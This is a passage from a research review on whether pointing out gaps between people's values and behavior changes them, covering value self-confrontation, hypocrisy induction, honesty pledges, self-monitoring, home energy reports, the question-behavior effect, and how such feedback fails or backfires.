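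McLellan argues that words like "equality" are so vague that students don't quite trust their own rankings. When their classmates' list looks about right, they become convinced that the exercise measures something real, and only then do their own rankings bother them. They need to be given an interpretation because few people will volunteer an unflattering one of themselves. When he asked students to write their own interpretation of the tables, their ranking of equality barely changed.

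Conformity is a simpler explanation, but it accounts only for the rise in freedom's ranking, not equality's. The experimenter had hinted that students were too attached to their own freedom, yet students ranked freedom higher in the versions that worked. The table of classmates' rankings may explain why. It listed freedom second because freedom had the second-best average, but the average student in the control group ranked freedom only about sixth. A typical student would therefore have seen freedom several places higher in the table than on her own list, and may have moved it up accordingly. The table put equality tenth and the control group ranked it about ninth, so a student who copied her classmates would have had no reason to raise it.

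*Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change* (Paris, 1980) compared the two explanations directly and got results that contradict McLellan's. Students who saw only the rankings of a group they might identify with did not raise their ranking of equality significantly more than a control group, which is evidence against conformity. But neither did students who went through a near copy of Rokeach's procedure. Only students who received a message implying that their values clashed with their view of themselves, with no information about anyone else, raised equality significantly more than the control group. Their treatment was close to the version that failed at Michigan State. These students also scored highest on the measures of behavior, though not significantly so. Because the two dissertations conflict, it is unclear whether people need to know what others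 value before they become dissatisfied with their own values.

Another experiment at Michigan State, with 116 students, changed the topic instead of the kind of feedback. One version replaced freedom with happiness, so the message implied that students cared about their own happiness and not about other people's. Six weeks later, these students ranked equality 2.3 places higher than before, compared with 0.5 in the control group. Their attitudes to civil rights had not changed. Another version also replaced civil rights with labor unions, and equality rose no more than in the control group.

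The version about unions had no detectable effect, which suggests that exposing a contradiction is not enough. Perhaps students on an American campus in 1970 were hurt more by the suggestion that they were indifferent to civil rights than by the same suggestion about unions. But the real figures on unions also made a weaker case, since supporters ranked equality seventh and opponents thirteenth, whereas for civil rights the gap was twelve places. Only 37 students saw the union version, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Attitudes did not change in the happiness version, which suggests that people can rank a value higher without changing their views on a closely related issue. But Rokeach's own students took more than three weeks to change their views, so a later change is possible.

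### Weight loss, the army and television

The best result outside civil rights is on weight loss. *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss* (Schwartz and Inbar-Saban, 1988) first found that people who had succeeded in losing weight tended to value wisdom above happiness, more than people who had failed did. The study then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to value self-confrontation based on this finding, to group discussion, or to no treatment. Over two months, the self-confrontation group lost more weight than either other group, and the loss persisted for another year.

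This is a stronger test than Rokeach's because the discussion group also received time and attention. Weight is also harder to exaggerate than an attitude. But each group had only about 29 people. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban also found changes in participants' values that suggest they came to value wisdom more relative to happiness, and that this led to the weight loss. This evidence is weaker than the trial itself, because succeeding at losing weight may lead people to value wisdom more.

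The US Army had less success. Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983), in *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, surveyed new infantry officers and selected 178 who gave a low rating to one of three values that successful senior officers rated highly: a sense of accomplishment, national security and physical fitness. About half received a letter telling them that they had rated the value lower than their peers had and that the colonels at the Army War College rated it rather high, and the rest got no letter.

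By the end of the 14-week course, officers who got the letter had raised their ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale, but so had officers who didn't get it. Unusually low scores tend to move back toward the average, so without a control group the letter would have seemed to work. On performance, the letter seemed to help only officers who had given accomplishment a low rating. They earned better marks for leadership in the field and ran two miles in less time than similar officers who didn't get the letter. But that comparison was between 19 officers and 21, and the researchers tested three values against five measures of performance, which gave them fifteen chances to find a difference.

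A letter is also a much less intensive treatment than a classroom session. But Pleban and colleagues blame the failure mainly on the weak link between the three values and performance, since raising a value won't improve behavior it doesn't drive.

The largest trial tested a half-hour television program on values (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984, *The Great American Values Test*). The local stations of all three national networks showed it at the same time in one part of Washington State, while a comparable city did not receive it. Some weeks later, residents of both places got letters asking for donations to groups that opposed racism, opposed sexism or protected the environment. People who had watched the program without interruption gave several times as much as people who had not watched it. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may already have been more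 generous or more interested in such causes. Comparing everyone in the two places avoids that problem, but it dilutes any effect by including people who didn't watch.

Pleban and colleagues list earlier experiments in which value self-confrontation changed smoking, teaching and how long people held eye contact. *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (Grube et al., 1994), a review written partly by the method's developers, concludes that it can produce long-term change but that the psychological mechanism remains unclear. The conclusion about long-term change relies heavily on a few successful trials, and the army's experience suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily to every value an organization wants people to hold.

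### Who chooses the value?

The main objection to value self-confrontation is that it steers people toward a value the experimenter has picked. Rokeach's students ranked 18 values, but the experimenter discussed only two of them and interpreted one pattern harshly. A student who ranked freedom first and equality eleventh might have meant that nobody can win equality without freedom, but the procedure didn't allow for that interpretation. Someone who wanted to make the same students more religious could have started with their low ranking of salvation.

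McLellan replies that the experimenter has much less power than this suggests. He argues that people change only when a value conflicts with how they already see themselves, and that the experimenter only helps them notice the conflict. So the method could not turn egalitarians against equality, because they would not be dissatisfied with ranking it high.

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested this claim on college students who had all ranked equality between thirteenth and eighteenth. He expected the low ranking to conflict with one group's view of themselves and to fit the other's. Five weeks after self-confrontation, equality's ranking had risen significantly in the first group but not in the second. This supports the defenders, although a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other do not by themselves show that the changes differed.

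McLellan also discusses an attempt to make black students at a southern university more militant. The experimenter told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first were unrealistic and cared too little about the oppression of their own people. Students who ranked their values again right away had moved in the intended direction, but the effect had disappeared among those who did so three or six weeks later. McLellan suggests that these students probably did not see themselves as opposed to peace, so the message exposed no real contradiction. This may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the results. He concedes that researchers had never measured the self-image on which the whole theory depends. They assumed that most students thought of themselves as fair and democratic. Unless someone measures self-image in advance, a defender of the theory can explain any failure by saying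 that the value did not fit the students' self-image.

A later experiment shows that values can easily be moved in either direction, at least for a few minutes. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) drew on a theory that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Concern for others is opposite self-interest, and openness to new things is opposite tradition and order. Students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values and then saw an invented ranking presented as the average of their fellow students' rankings. For some students, the list put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top. For others it favored ambition, social power, recognition and success, and two more groups saw lists that favored openness or tradition. The students read a flattering description of people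 with these priorities, explained the priorities in their own words, and then ranked 16 other values.

Students who had seen the unselfish list moved unselfish values such as forgiveness and social justice up by an average of 2.3 places and self-interested ones such as wealth and authority down by 2.6. The self-interested list had almost exactly the opposite effect, raising self-interested values by 2.3 places and lowering unselfish ones by 2.5. Some values have to fall in a ranking when others rise, but almost all of these falls were among the opposing values, while values elsewhere on the circle stayed about where they had been.

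This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method only moves people toward their existing self-image, unless Cardiff students see themselves as both selfless and power-seeking. However, Maio and colleagues measured the students again in the same session, and the students at the southern university also changed their rankings at first. Defenders of the claim could say that people will follow almost any suggestion for an hour but keep only the changes that suit them. An experiment that pushed people in both directions and tested them again a month later would do much to settle the question.

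The Cardiff results also point to a side effect that most trials of the method would miss, because those trials measure only the values they are meant to raise. In four long-term studies of people whose values changed without any experimenter's help, *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* also found that conflicting values moved in opposite directions. Behavior may shift in the same way. In another experiment by Maio and colleagues, exposing people to words about achievement made them more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many effects of this kind, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, feedback that persuaded the father with 26 takeaway orders to put more weight on success at work could make him less patient when helping his daughter with fractions.

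The objection is more serious in some cases than in others. The overweight adults in the weight-loss trial were in a study about losing weight, and wisdom was a means to that end. Rokeach's students had not asked anyone to help them become more egalitarian, although the figures he showed them were real. The students in Cardiff changed their rankings in response to made-up information, so it would be strange to say they had discovered something about themselves. The same objection would apply to an AI system that decided which of its user's values to bring up.

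### Reminders and pledges

Some researchers have tried a gentler approach, in which people think about a moral standard just before they have a chance to break it, without being shown a past failure or an unflattering ranking. This is roughly the standards step of hypocrisy induction on its own. Its advantage is that researchers can often measure moral conduct directly.

Daniel Batson and his colleagues used a mirror in the experiments they published in 1999 as *Moral Hypocrisy*. Each student had to assign one task to themselves and another to a participant they would never meet. One task could earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers told the students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin. They gave each student a coin and left them to decide alone.

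Students who flip a fair coin to decide who gets the better task should give it to the other person about half the time. Among those who flipped it in an ordinary room, 85% ended up with the better task themselves, so many of them seem to have found a way around a result they disliked. Among those who flipped it while facing a mirror, the split was even. Batson's explanation is that people who see themselves find it harder to avoid comparing their behavior with the standard they have just read. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But both groups knew the standard and chose to flip the coin, and many in the first group evidently cheated anyway.

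A more famous experiment used only a reminder. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, for a chance to win money. Some reported their own scores and kept their answer sheets, so they could cheat undetected. Of these, the students who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.2 grids on average, while those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.8. Students who could not cheat solved about 3.1. Recalling the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

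Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the result in a study of 5,786 participants at 25 laboratories, which followed a plan published in advance. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more solved grids than people who had listed books. The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to the original 1.5 or so.

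The failure does not show that every moral reminder is useless. Only one of the commandments deals directly with lying, and many participants may not have connected them with a number puzzle. Jekauc and colleagues' warning about mismatched measures applies here too.

Honesty pledges are more specific. Just before filling in a form or reporting a result, a person promises to do it truthfully. A 2024 meta-analysis found an average effect of g = 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who made a pledge was more honest than about 61% of people who did not. The effect is small, but adding a pledge takes almost no time or money.

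Oaths vary widely around this average. In an experiment also published in 2024, Zickfeld and colleagues collected 21 oaths from researchers in the field and tested them on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they earned money and then declared their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best cut evasion nearly in half. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither the experts nor members of the public could predict which oaths would work best.

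Every participant played the same game, so the differences between the oaths' effects must come mainly from their wording or from chance. This makes the experiment a better guide than a comparison of separate studies. But the stakes were low, and participants made their declaration only minutes after the oath. A taxpayer who signs a pledge in January and fills in the return in April has three months to forget the pledge and far more money to gain by breaking it.

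## Do trackers, usage reports and questions about behavior close the gap?

A fitness tracker gives its wearer a new number every day, whereas a pledge may be made only once. Trackers and usage reports also take less effort than the methods described so far, since nobody has to make a speech or rank their values. On average, people who get this kind of information do somewhat better than people who don't, but in many cases the information has made no difference or made things worse.

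Part of the trouble is that "behavioral feedback" can mean several things. The delivery company could tell the father only that he ordered 26 times this month. If he had told the company that he wanted to order no more than 17 times, it could compare his total with that goal. It could also compare him with similar families, who ordered nine times. Or it could criticize him for relying too much on takeaway.

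Only the comparison with his own goal is feedback on a gap between his values and his behavior. The bare record can also show him that gap if he has a goal in mind when he reads it. The comparison with similar families could mislead him, because he never set out to be like them and might choose more than nine orders after thinking it over.

Most everyday tools combine these kinds of feedback. A typical step counter records steps, compares them with a target the manufacturer picked, and congratulates the wearer for reaching it. A trial of such a tool can show that the combination works without showing which part mattered.

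### Feedback on performance

The broadest evidence is about task performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of d = 0.41, which means the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of people who got none. But in more than a third of cases, feedback lowered performance. Neither chance differences between samples nor the theories available at the time could explain this.

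Kluger and DeNisi report in a later article that telling people about their failures and telling them about their successes had similar effects on average. This fits poorly with the obvious guess that bad news discourages people, and also with control theory, which predicts more effort after failure than after success.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed instead that feedback works less well the more it shifts attention from the task to the self. A message about 26 orders keeps the father thinking about dinner, while a message that he is not the parent he claims to be makes him think about himself. He may then spend the evening defending his record as a parent instead of cooking. If they are right, Aronson's method is risky because it relies on threatening people's view of themselves. But most of this research is about performing a task well, which is different from living up to a value.

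### Keeping track of a goal

Self-monitoring means keeping track of one's own behavior, by hand or with a device. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 138 studies with almost 20,000 participants. Each study randomly assigned people either to a program that encouraged them to monitor their progress toward a goal or to a comparison group. This is the large body of research closest to feedback on a value-behavior gap, because monitoring progress means comparing one's behavior with a standard.

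The programs made people monitor themselves far more often (d = 1.98) but had a much smaller effect on whether they reached their goals (d = 0.40, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.48). Webb and Sheeran found a change in behavior of about the same size in experiments that strengthened people's intentions.

The true effect may be smaller still. Among the 138 studies, the smaller ones tended to report larger effects, a pattern that appears when researchers don't publish small studies that found little effect. A method called trim and fill estimates how many such studies are missing and recalculates the average as if they were included. It added 31 hypothetical results and cut the effect on goal attainment to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think this correction is too large, because the method can overcorrect when true effects differ between studies. When they looked only at studies with at least 35 people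 per group, they found an effect of 0.33. A true effect between 0.2 and 0.35 seems a fair guess.

How people monitored themselves also made a difference:

| How people monitored their progress | Studies | Effect on reaching the goal (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the results private | 14 | 0.19 |
| Reported the results to someone | 95 | 0.47 |
| Monitored in public, such as at a weight-loss class | 3 | 0.55 |
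| Did not write the results down | 32 | 0.29 |
| Wrote the results down or otherwise recorded them | 106 | 0.43 |

The estimate for public monitoring is nearly useless, since it rests on three studies and its interval runs from −0.16 to 1.26. Much more evidence supports the difference between private and reported monitoring. Reporting may help because people feel accountable when somebody else will see their numbers, or because they want to please the researchers. In the second case, the benefit might disappear when the study ends. Harkin and colleagues suggest that recording helps because people find it harder to ignore or explain away a number they have written down.

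A 1986 experiment, which the same review describes, shows how simple a record can be. Researchers asked women on diets to taste chocolates and eat as many as they needed to judge them. Some women left their wrappers on the table, while others dropped them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. The women with wrappers in front of them ate fewer chocolates, even though nobody had compared them with anyone or criticized them. But the experimenter would also have been able to see the wrappers on the table, so embarrassment may have contributed.

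The effect also depends on what people monitor. Programs that had people monitor a behavior, such as snacking, had a large effect on behavior (0.79) but no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Programs that had people monitor an outcome changed outcomes (0.62) but did not reliably change any particular behavior (0.17). A value is usually even broader than an outcome. If the father rated his family life every Sunday, he might improve it in some way, but the rating probably wouldn't get him to cook on Monday. Counting dinners might get him to cook without improving his family life.

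Monitoring can also fail completely. Five of the studies used pedometers, and although wearers monitored themselves a lot, the average effect on their goals was 0.02. In another experiment, people who tracked their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps they took a low reading to mean they could safely stay out longer, as control theory would predict.

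There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to moral or personal values. First, 114 of the 138 studies involved specific groups, mostly people with a medical condition or excess weight. A patient with diabetes who checks her blood sugar has a definite target, a measuring device and a strong interest in the result, while someone who wants to be fairer to his colleagues has none of these. Second, the programs usually did more than encourage monitoring. In one 16-week program on exercise and diet, the activity diary was one of 15 techniques. The table also compares different studies, so a program in which people reported their results may have been better in other ways too.

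### Letters about electricity

Home energy reports offer a large-scale test. Opower produces these letters for utilities, which mail them to customers every month or every few months. By 2014, 6.2 million American households were receiving them. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied three of the programs, which covered 234,000 households. The programs randomly assigned households to get the letters or not. After about two years, they stopped sending letters to a random share of the recipients.

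The first page of the letter compares a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar homes. The second page might compare it with the household's own use in earlier years, and it offers tips suited to the customer. A home that uses a lot of electricity in summer is more likely to get advice about efficient air conditioners.

The savings are small. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011), Hunt Allcott put the average reduction across Opower's early programs at about 2%. Households in the three long-running programs used roughly 30 kilowatt-hours a day beforehand, so a 2% cut would save about as much each day as a 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours. But the letters are cheap, and Allcott and Rogers estimate that the savings came to between $100 and $149 of electricity per household over four to five years.

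One of the utilities had meters that recorded daily use, so the researchers could see how households responded to each letter. At first, households cut their use within days of a letter's arrival, then increased it again so quickly that the savings might have disappeared within months without more letters. After the first four letters, the immediate drops were only about a fifth as large, but use also rose less between letters.

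When the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. At 15% a year, a household that had been saving 2% would still be saving about 1.2% three years later. In the third to fifth years, savings were 50 to 60% larger in households that kept getting letters than in those whose letters had stopped.

Allcott and Rogers suggest that a letter initially works as a reminder, so people switch off lights for a week or two and then lose interest. When the letters keep coming, some people form habits or buy more efficient appliances, and those changes continue after the letters stop. The letters also led more households to join the utilities' efficiency programs, which cover things like insulation and refrigerators, but this accounted for only a small part of the savings.

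This is stronger evidence of lasting change than anything in the hypocrisy literature. The results came from meters, so nobody could exaggerate, and the groups contained thousands of households instead of 20 swimmers. But it is weak evidence about value-behavior gaps, because nobody asked these households whether they wanted to save energy, and the first page of the letter compared them with their neighbors. Some customers may have cut back because they care about the environment, and others because they disliked being the wasteful house on the street. The households without letters got no other mail about energy, so the trials can't show whether a monthly leaflet of tips would have worked as well.

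### Asking is already an intervention

Just asking people about a behavior can change it, which complicates much of this research. Steven Sherman demonstrated this "question-behavior effect" in 1980 by asking some students to predict how they would behave. When the behavior was socially desirable, 31% of students who had made a prediction later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. When it was undesirable, 40% of those who had made a prediction reported doing it, compared with 68% of those who hadn't.

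Later effects were much smaller. Three meta-analyses appeared within about a year and a half: *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016), and *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016).

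| Review | Tests | Average effect (d or g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 |

(Spangenberg and colleagues report their result as r = 0.137. The table gives the equivalent d.)

Even these averages are probably too high. Wood and colleagues included only published studies and found signs that weak results were missing. Correcting for this with trim and fill reduced their estimate to 0.15. The same correction reduced Wilding and colleagues' estimate to 0.08, and the 27 tests they judged to be at low risk of bias gave a similar estimate, 0.07. An effect of that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. An experiment would need around 3,200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

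The effect also depends on what people are asked. In the review by Wilding and colleagues, asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.25, while asking about their behavior itself had an effect of only 0.07. Plain questions also seem better at getting people to start a behavior than at getting them to stop one. In the same review, questions led people to do somewhat more of the healthy things, such as flossing, but hardly changed unhealthy ones such as drinking, and Wood and colleagues found no reliable effect on risky or undesirable behavior.

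Researchers haven't settled why asking people about a behavior changes it. A question may bring an attitude to mind, so that someone who approves of voting becomes more likely to vote. It may make the act easier to picture, and people may mistake that ease for an inclination to do it. It may prompt them to form an intention. Or it may cause dissonance by reminding them of what they ought to do and of the times they didn't.

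Only the dissonance explanation involves a gap between values and behavior. If it is correct, simply asking people about their behavior is a mild form of hypocrisy induction, as Dickerson and colleagues suggested about their survey of swimmers. If it is wrong, part of the apparent effect of hypocrisy may come from being asked rather than from feeling like a hypocrite.

The reviews disagree on this point. Wood and colleagues rated how uncomfortable people in each study would have felt about acting against their answers. The ratings did not predict the size of the effect, and the other explanations predicted it little better. Spangenberg and colleagues used each explanation to predict when the effect would be larger, then checked the predictions against their 104 studies. Seven of the 12 predictions from explanations based on consistency, mainly dissonance, were right, as were five of the ten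 from explanations based on motivation. Explanations based on attitudes and on ease each produced two correct predictions.

The score modestly favors the dissonance explanation. Eric Spangenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some predictions test a theory more severely than others, so the score is only a rough guide. One of the failed predictions also looks serious. Dissonance should be stronger when people can't answer anonymously, but the largest effects came from computer surveys, which are relatively anonymous. Spangenberg had also helped propose the dissonance explanation.

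Wilding and colleagues describe a more direct test, on screening for bowel cancer. Of the people who filled in a questionnaire about screening without payment, 97.8% returned their test kits, compared with 94.3% of those who got £5 for the same questionnaire and 94.5% of those whose questionnaire was about something else. This resembles Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the boring task, in which a good payment removed the dissonance. But across the studies in Wood and colleagues' review, the effect was larger when people were paid (0.36) than when they weren't (0.19). Paid studies probably differed from unpaid ones in other ways, so the screening experiment is the better evidence, but it needs repeating.

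Whatever the explanation, the effect complicates tests of feedback on a gap. To show people a gap, a researcher first has to ask what they value and often what they do. Suppose a study compares people who answered these questions and got feedback with people it never contacted, and finds an improvement of 0.2. The questions alone could account for between a third and all of that, depending on which estimate is right. To tell whether seeing the gap helped, the study needs a third group that answers the same questions but gets no feedback.

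Rokeach's control students, who also ranked their values, served this purpose, as did the survey-only group in the shower study. The electricity trials avoid the issue because the researchers didn't have to ask anyone anything.

However, if everyone is asked the same questions and the questions alone improve behavior, the control group improves too. The experiment then understates how much the whole package would help people who hadn't been asked. A design with four groups solves this by giving feedback to half of the people who were asked and half of those who weren't. It is expensive, and Wilding and colleagues found only eight tests that used it. In those tests, asking had an average effect of 0.02, with an interval wide enough to include both zero and most of the estimates above.

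### What the better tools add

Knowing about a gap seems to help more when the tool also makes it easier to act. In the review by Harkin and colleagues, programs that had people plan when, where and how they would act had an effect of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for programs that didn't. Programs that pointed out the discrepancy between people's behavior and their goal had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for planning was larger. These comparisons are between different programs, so other differences between the programs could explain the results. Still, the results fit what Sheeran and Webb say about people who intend to act and don't.

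Immediate feedback on behavior was also associated with larger effects (0.68), though only six studies provided it. The father gets his monthly summary of 26 orders too late to change any of those evenings. A message at five o'clock that he has ordered twice this week and has pasta in the cupboard would reach him while he can still cook.

Repetition also matters. If the utilities had sent one electricity letter and checked the meters three months later, the letters would have looked like a failure. Allcott and Rogers calculate that sending letters often at first, and then less often as habits form, is more than three times as cost-effective as a single round. Most hypocrisy experiments intervene only once, which is comparable to sending a single letter.

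Some tools also let people set a limit before they are tempted. Harkin and colleagues cite research finding that people who had kept weight off tended to weigh themselves and to have a definite trigger for taking action, such as gaining ten pounds. That research can't show that the trigger caused their success, but experiments on phone use come closer.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 Americans who had installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set their own daily time limits. Over 12 weeks, that group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) on social media, web browsing and video than the others. Nobody paid them to cut down or told them what limit to choose. Since the app recorded everyone's use, being tracked can't explain the difference.

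In the same experiment, researchers also paid some people to cut down on these apps. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Payment therefore had a larger effect than the limits at first, but its effect faded quickly, whereas the limits kept working because people could go on using them.

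In a smaller experiment, described in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, Laura Zimmermann and Michael Sobolev (2023) divided 112 participants into three groups. One group only tracked their screen time, another committed to time limits, and the third switched their phones to a gray display. The gray display reduced screen time immediately, while limits reduced it less and more gradually. The gray display only makes a phone less appealing, without giving people any information about their values or behavior.

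The father could ask the delivery company for something similar, such as a cap of 17 orders a month that takes a day to lift. He would set it on a Sunday, when he is rested and means to cook, and it would still apply on a Thursday at six o'clock, when he is tired. The cap would help if he orders because he is tired. If he orders because his daughter needs his help with her fractions, it would only make helping her harder.

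## When does pointing out a gap fail or backfire?

The father could accept a cap on takeaway orders without feeling bad about himself. A message that he doesn't live up to his own values is harder to accept, and he may defend himself against it instead of cooking more. The message fails if he cooks no more than he would have without it, and backfires if he cooks less or talks himself out of caring. Researchers have found several ways people relieve the discomfort of a gap without changing their behavior, though much of the evidence comes from single experiments.

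### Finding excuses

Bosone and colleagues studied which excuses people use when they feel hypocritical. They recruited 222 people through social media, who all read a text about carbon emissions that stressed each individual's responsibility. One group then rated how often in the past month they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things. A second group rated how often they had done them, and a control group only read the text.

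People who had recalled their failures felt worse than the control group, averaging 2.66 against 1.93 on a five-point scale of negative feelings. They also agreed more that changing their habits was unnecessary (2.62 against 1.94 on a seven-point scale). But their intention to change was no stronger, with both groups averaging 5.39 out of 7. The 95% interval for the difference in intentions was about −0.3 to 0.3 standard deviations, so even its upper end was well below the average effect of about 0.75 in earlier hypocrisy experiments.

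The procedure may have been too weak, because people read about the standard instead of speaking up for it. The researchers also asked about excuses before intentions, so the questionnaire may have suggested excuses that people would not have thought of themselves. Even those who had recalled their failures mostly disagreed that change was unnecessary.

*Justifying our own counter-normative behaviors as a route for hypocrisy reduction?* reports a more direct test. Participants argued for protecting the environment, then either described their own lapses or justified them. Describing the lapses made people more willing to volunteer for the cause, but justifying them did not. In a second experiment, people who justified their lapses felt less discomfort and anxiety than people who described them. Justifying the lapses apparently relieved the discomfort that would otherwise have led people to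 help.

Asking the father why he ordered takeaway on Tuesday encourages him to make an excuse, and asking what he ordered avoids this. But anyone who wants to help him can only learn that he spent Tuesday evening on fractions by asking why.

Some people may not need an excuse, because their lapses don't bother them much. In *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* (Bran and Vaidis, 2020), 102 French students wrote an essay in favor of protecting the environment and then recalled either harmful or beneficial things they had done. The students who recalled harmful acts were not in a significantly worse mood than those who recalled beneficial ones. Among those who recalled harmful acts, students who listed more of them felt less pleasure, so the exercise may upset only people with many lapses to recall.

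### Caring less

Someone who makes excuses can still hold the value, but people can also decide that the value is less important. Carrie Fried found this in two experiments on recycling, published in 1998. Her participants went through the usual hypocrisy procedure, but in one version she also identified them personally with their lapses. She did not expect this to weaken the procedure, but those participants' behavior did not improve significantly.

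The second experiment suggested that these participants did feel dissonance. They relieved it by viewing recycling less favorably. Perhaps people whose names are attached to their failures can't easily deny them or quietly start afresh, but can still decide that recycling was never that important. If so, a message meant to promote a value can lead people to hold it less strongly.

This seems to conflict with what Harkin and colleagues found, that people make more progress when they report their results to someone. But people in those programs usually wanted to reach a goal, and they could report successes as well as failures. Fried's participants were identified only with what they had done wrong. An app that shares a user's whole record with a friend may therefore have a different effect from one that announces each missed target.

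### Making up for it elsewhere

People can also restore their view of themselves by doing an unrelated good deed. Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and two colleagues tested this in 1997 with a version of the condom experiment. After the hypocrisy procedure, some students could only donate to a project for homeless people, while others could either donate or buy condoms at a discount. Most of those who could only donate did so, but most of those with both options bought condoms and few donated. In a second experiment, most people chose to fix the original problem even when the alternative mattered more to their overall sense of worth.

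So people seem to prefer closing the gap itself but will accept a substitute. The father might see his 26 orders at 10 p.m., when it is too late to cook, and volunteer for the school fair instead. By the next day, he may no longer feel the need to cook.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a review of 132 effects from experiments with 14,443 people, supports the idea that people try to compensate for bad behavior. Participants who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were then more likely than control groups to do something good, such as helping or donating (g = 0.27). But the review found no reliable reduction in bad behavior in the studies that measured it. Guilt may therefore make people more generous without making them more honest, which is another reason to be careful with hypocrisy experiments that measure only volunteering.

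### Comfort in numbers

A gap between values and behavior bothers people less when others share it. McKimmie, Terry and colleagues (2003), in *I'm a hypocrite, but so is everyone else*, made people feel hypocritical and varied whether members of their own group seemed to behave the same way. People whose group did not share their lapses changed their attitudes most and came to identify less with the group. The others apparently had less discomfort to relieve. Because the study measured attitudes, it can't show whether people are also less likely to improve their behavior when their group shares their lapses.

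Studies of energy use provide better evidence about behavior. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households learned how much electricity they used compared with their neighbors. Heavy users cut back, but households that had used less than average increased their use. Adding a smiling face to the message for these households prevented most of the increase. Hunt Allcott found no such backfire in Opower's much larger trials. Even the lightest users saved a little on average, perhaps because Opower's letters also praised efficient households.

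The same could happen with the takeaway summary. Similar families order nine times a month, so the comparison would make the father look bad. But a mother who orders four times might conclude that she can order five more.

### Not looking

All these responses require the person to have seen the feedback. Thomas Webb, Betty Chang and Yael Benn, who named the Ostrich Problem in a 2013 paper, argued that people may also reject information they have seen. They also argued that people want to avoid having to make more effort, as well as protect their view of themselves. A father who opens the monthly summary and decides the company must have miscounted is rejecting the information, and sending it to him more often won't help.

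A 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang shows how avoiding information can affect behavior. Students chose between taking $6 and taking $5. In one version, they could see that another student would get $1 if they took the $6, but $5 if they took the $5, and 74% took the $5. In a second version, they had to click a button to see what the other student would get. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it. Among the students in this version whose choice of $6 would have cost the other student $4, only 38% took the $5.

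Those percentages come from groups of fewer than 20 students, but a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern across many experiments. When people could choose whether to receive free information about how their choices affected others, about 40% declined it. People given this option behaved altruistically about 16 percentage points less often than people who got the information automatically. These studies concern harm to a stranger, not a person's own record, so they are only indirect evidence about trackers. Still, they suggest that a report people have to open will do less good than a number they see automatically.

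### When feedback shows no gap

Accurate feedback often shows people that they have done well, which could lead to moral licensing. This means acting worse after a good deed, as if the deed had earned permission. After a message that he cooked five times last week, the father might feel free to order pizza all weekend.

In the experiment by Bosone and colleagues, people who had rated how often they did six environmentally friendly things felt more strongly than the control group that they had already done enough (2.99 against 2.37). Their intentions to do more were also lower (4.91 against 5.39), but this difference was not statistically significant. Another group was asked to recall failures on the same six behaviors. Only the wording of the question differed between these two groups, so whoever writes the feedback can present the same record as good or bad news.

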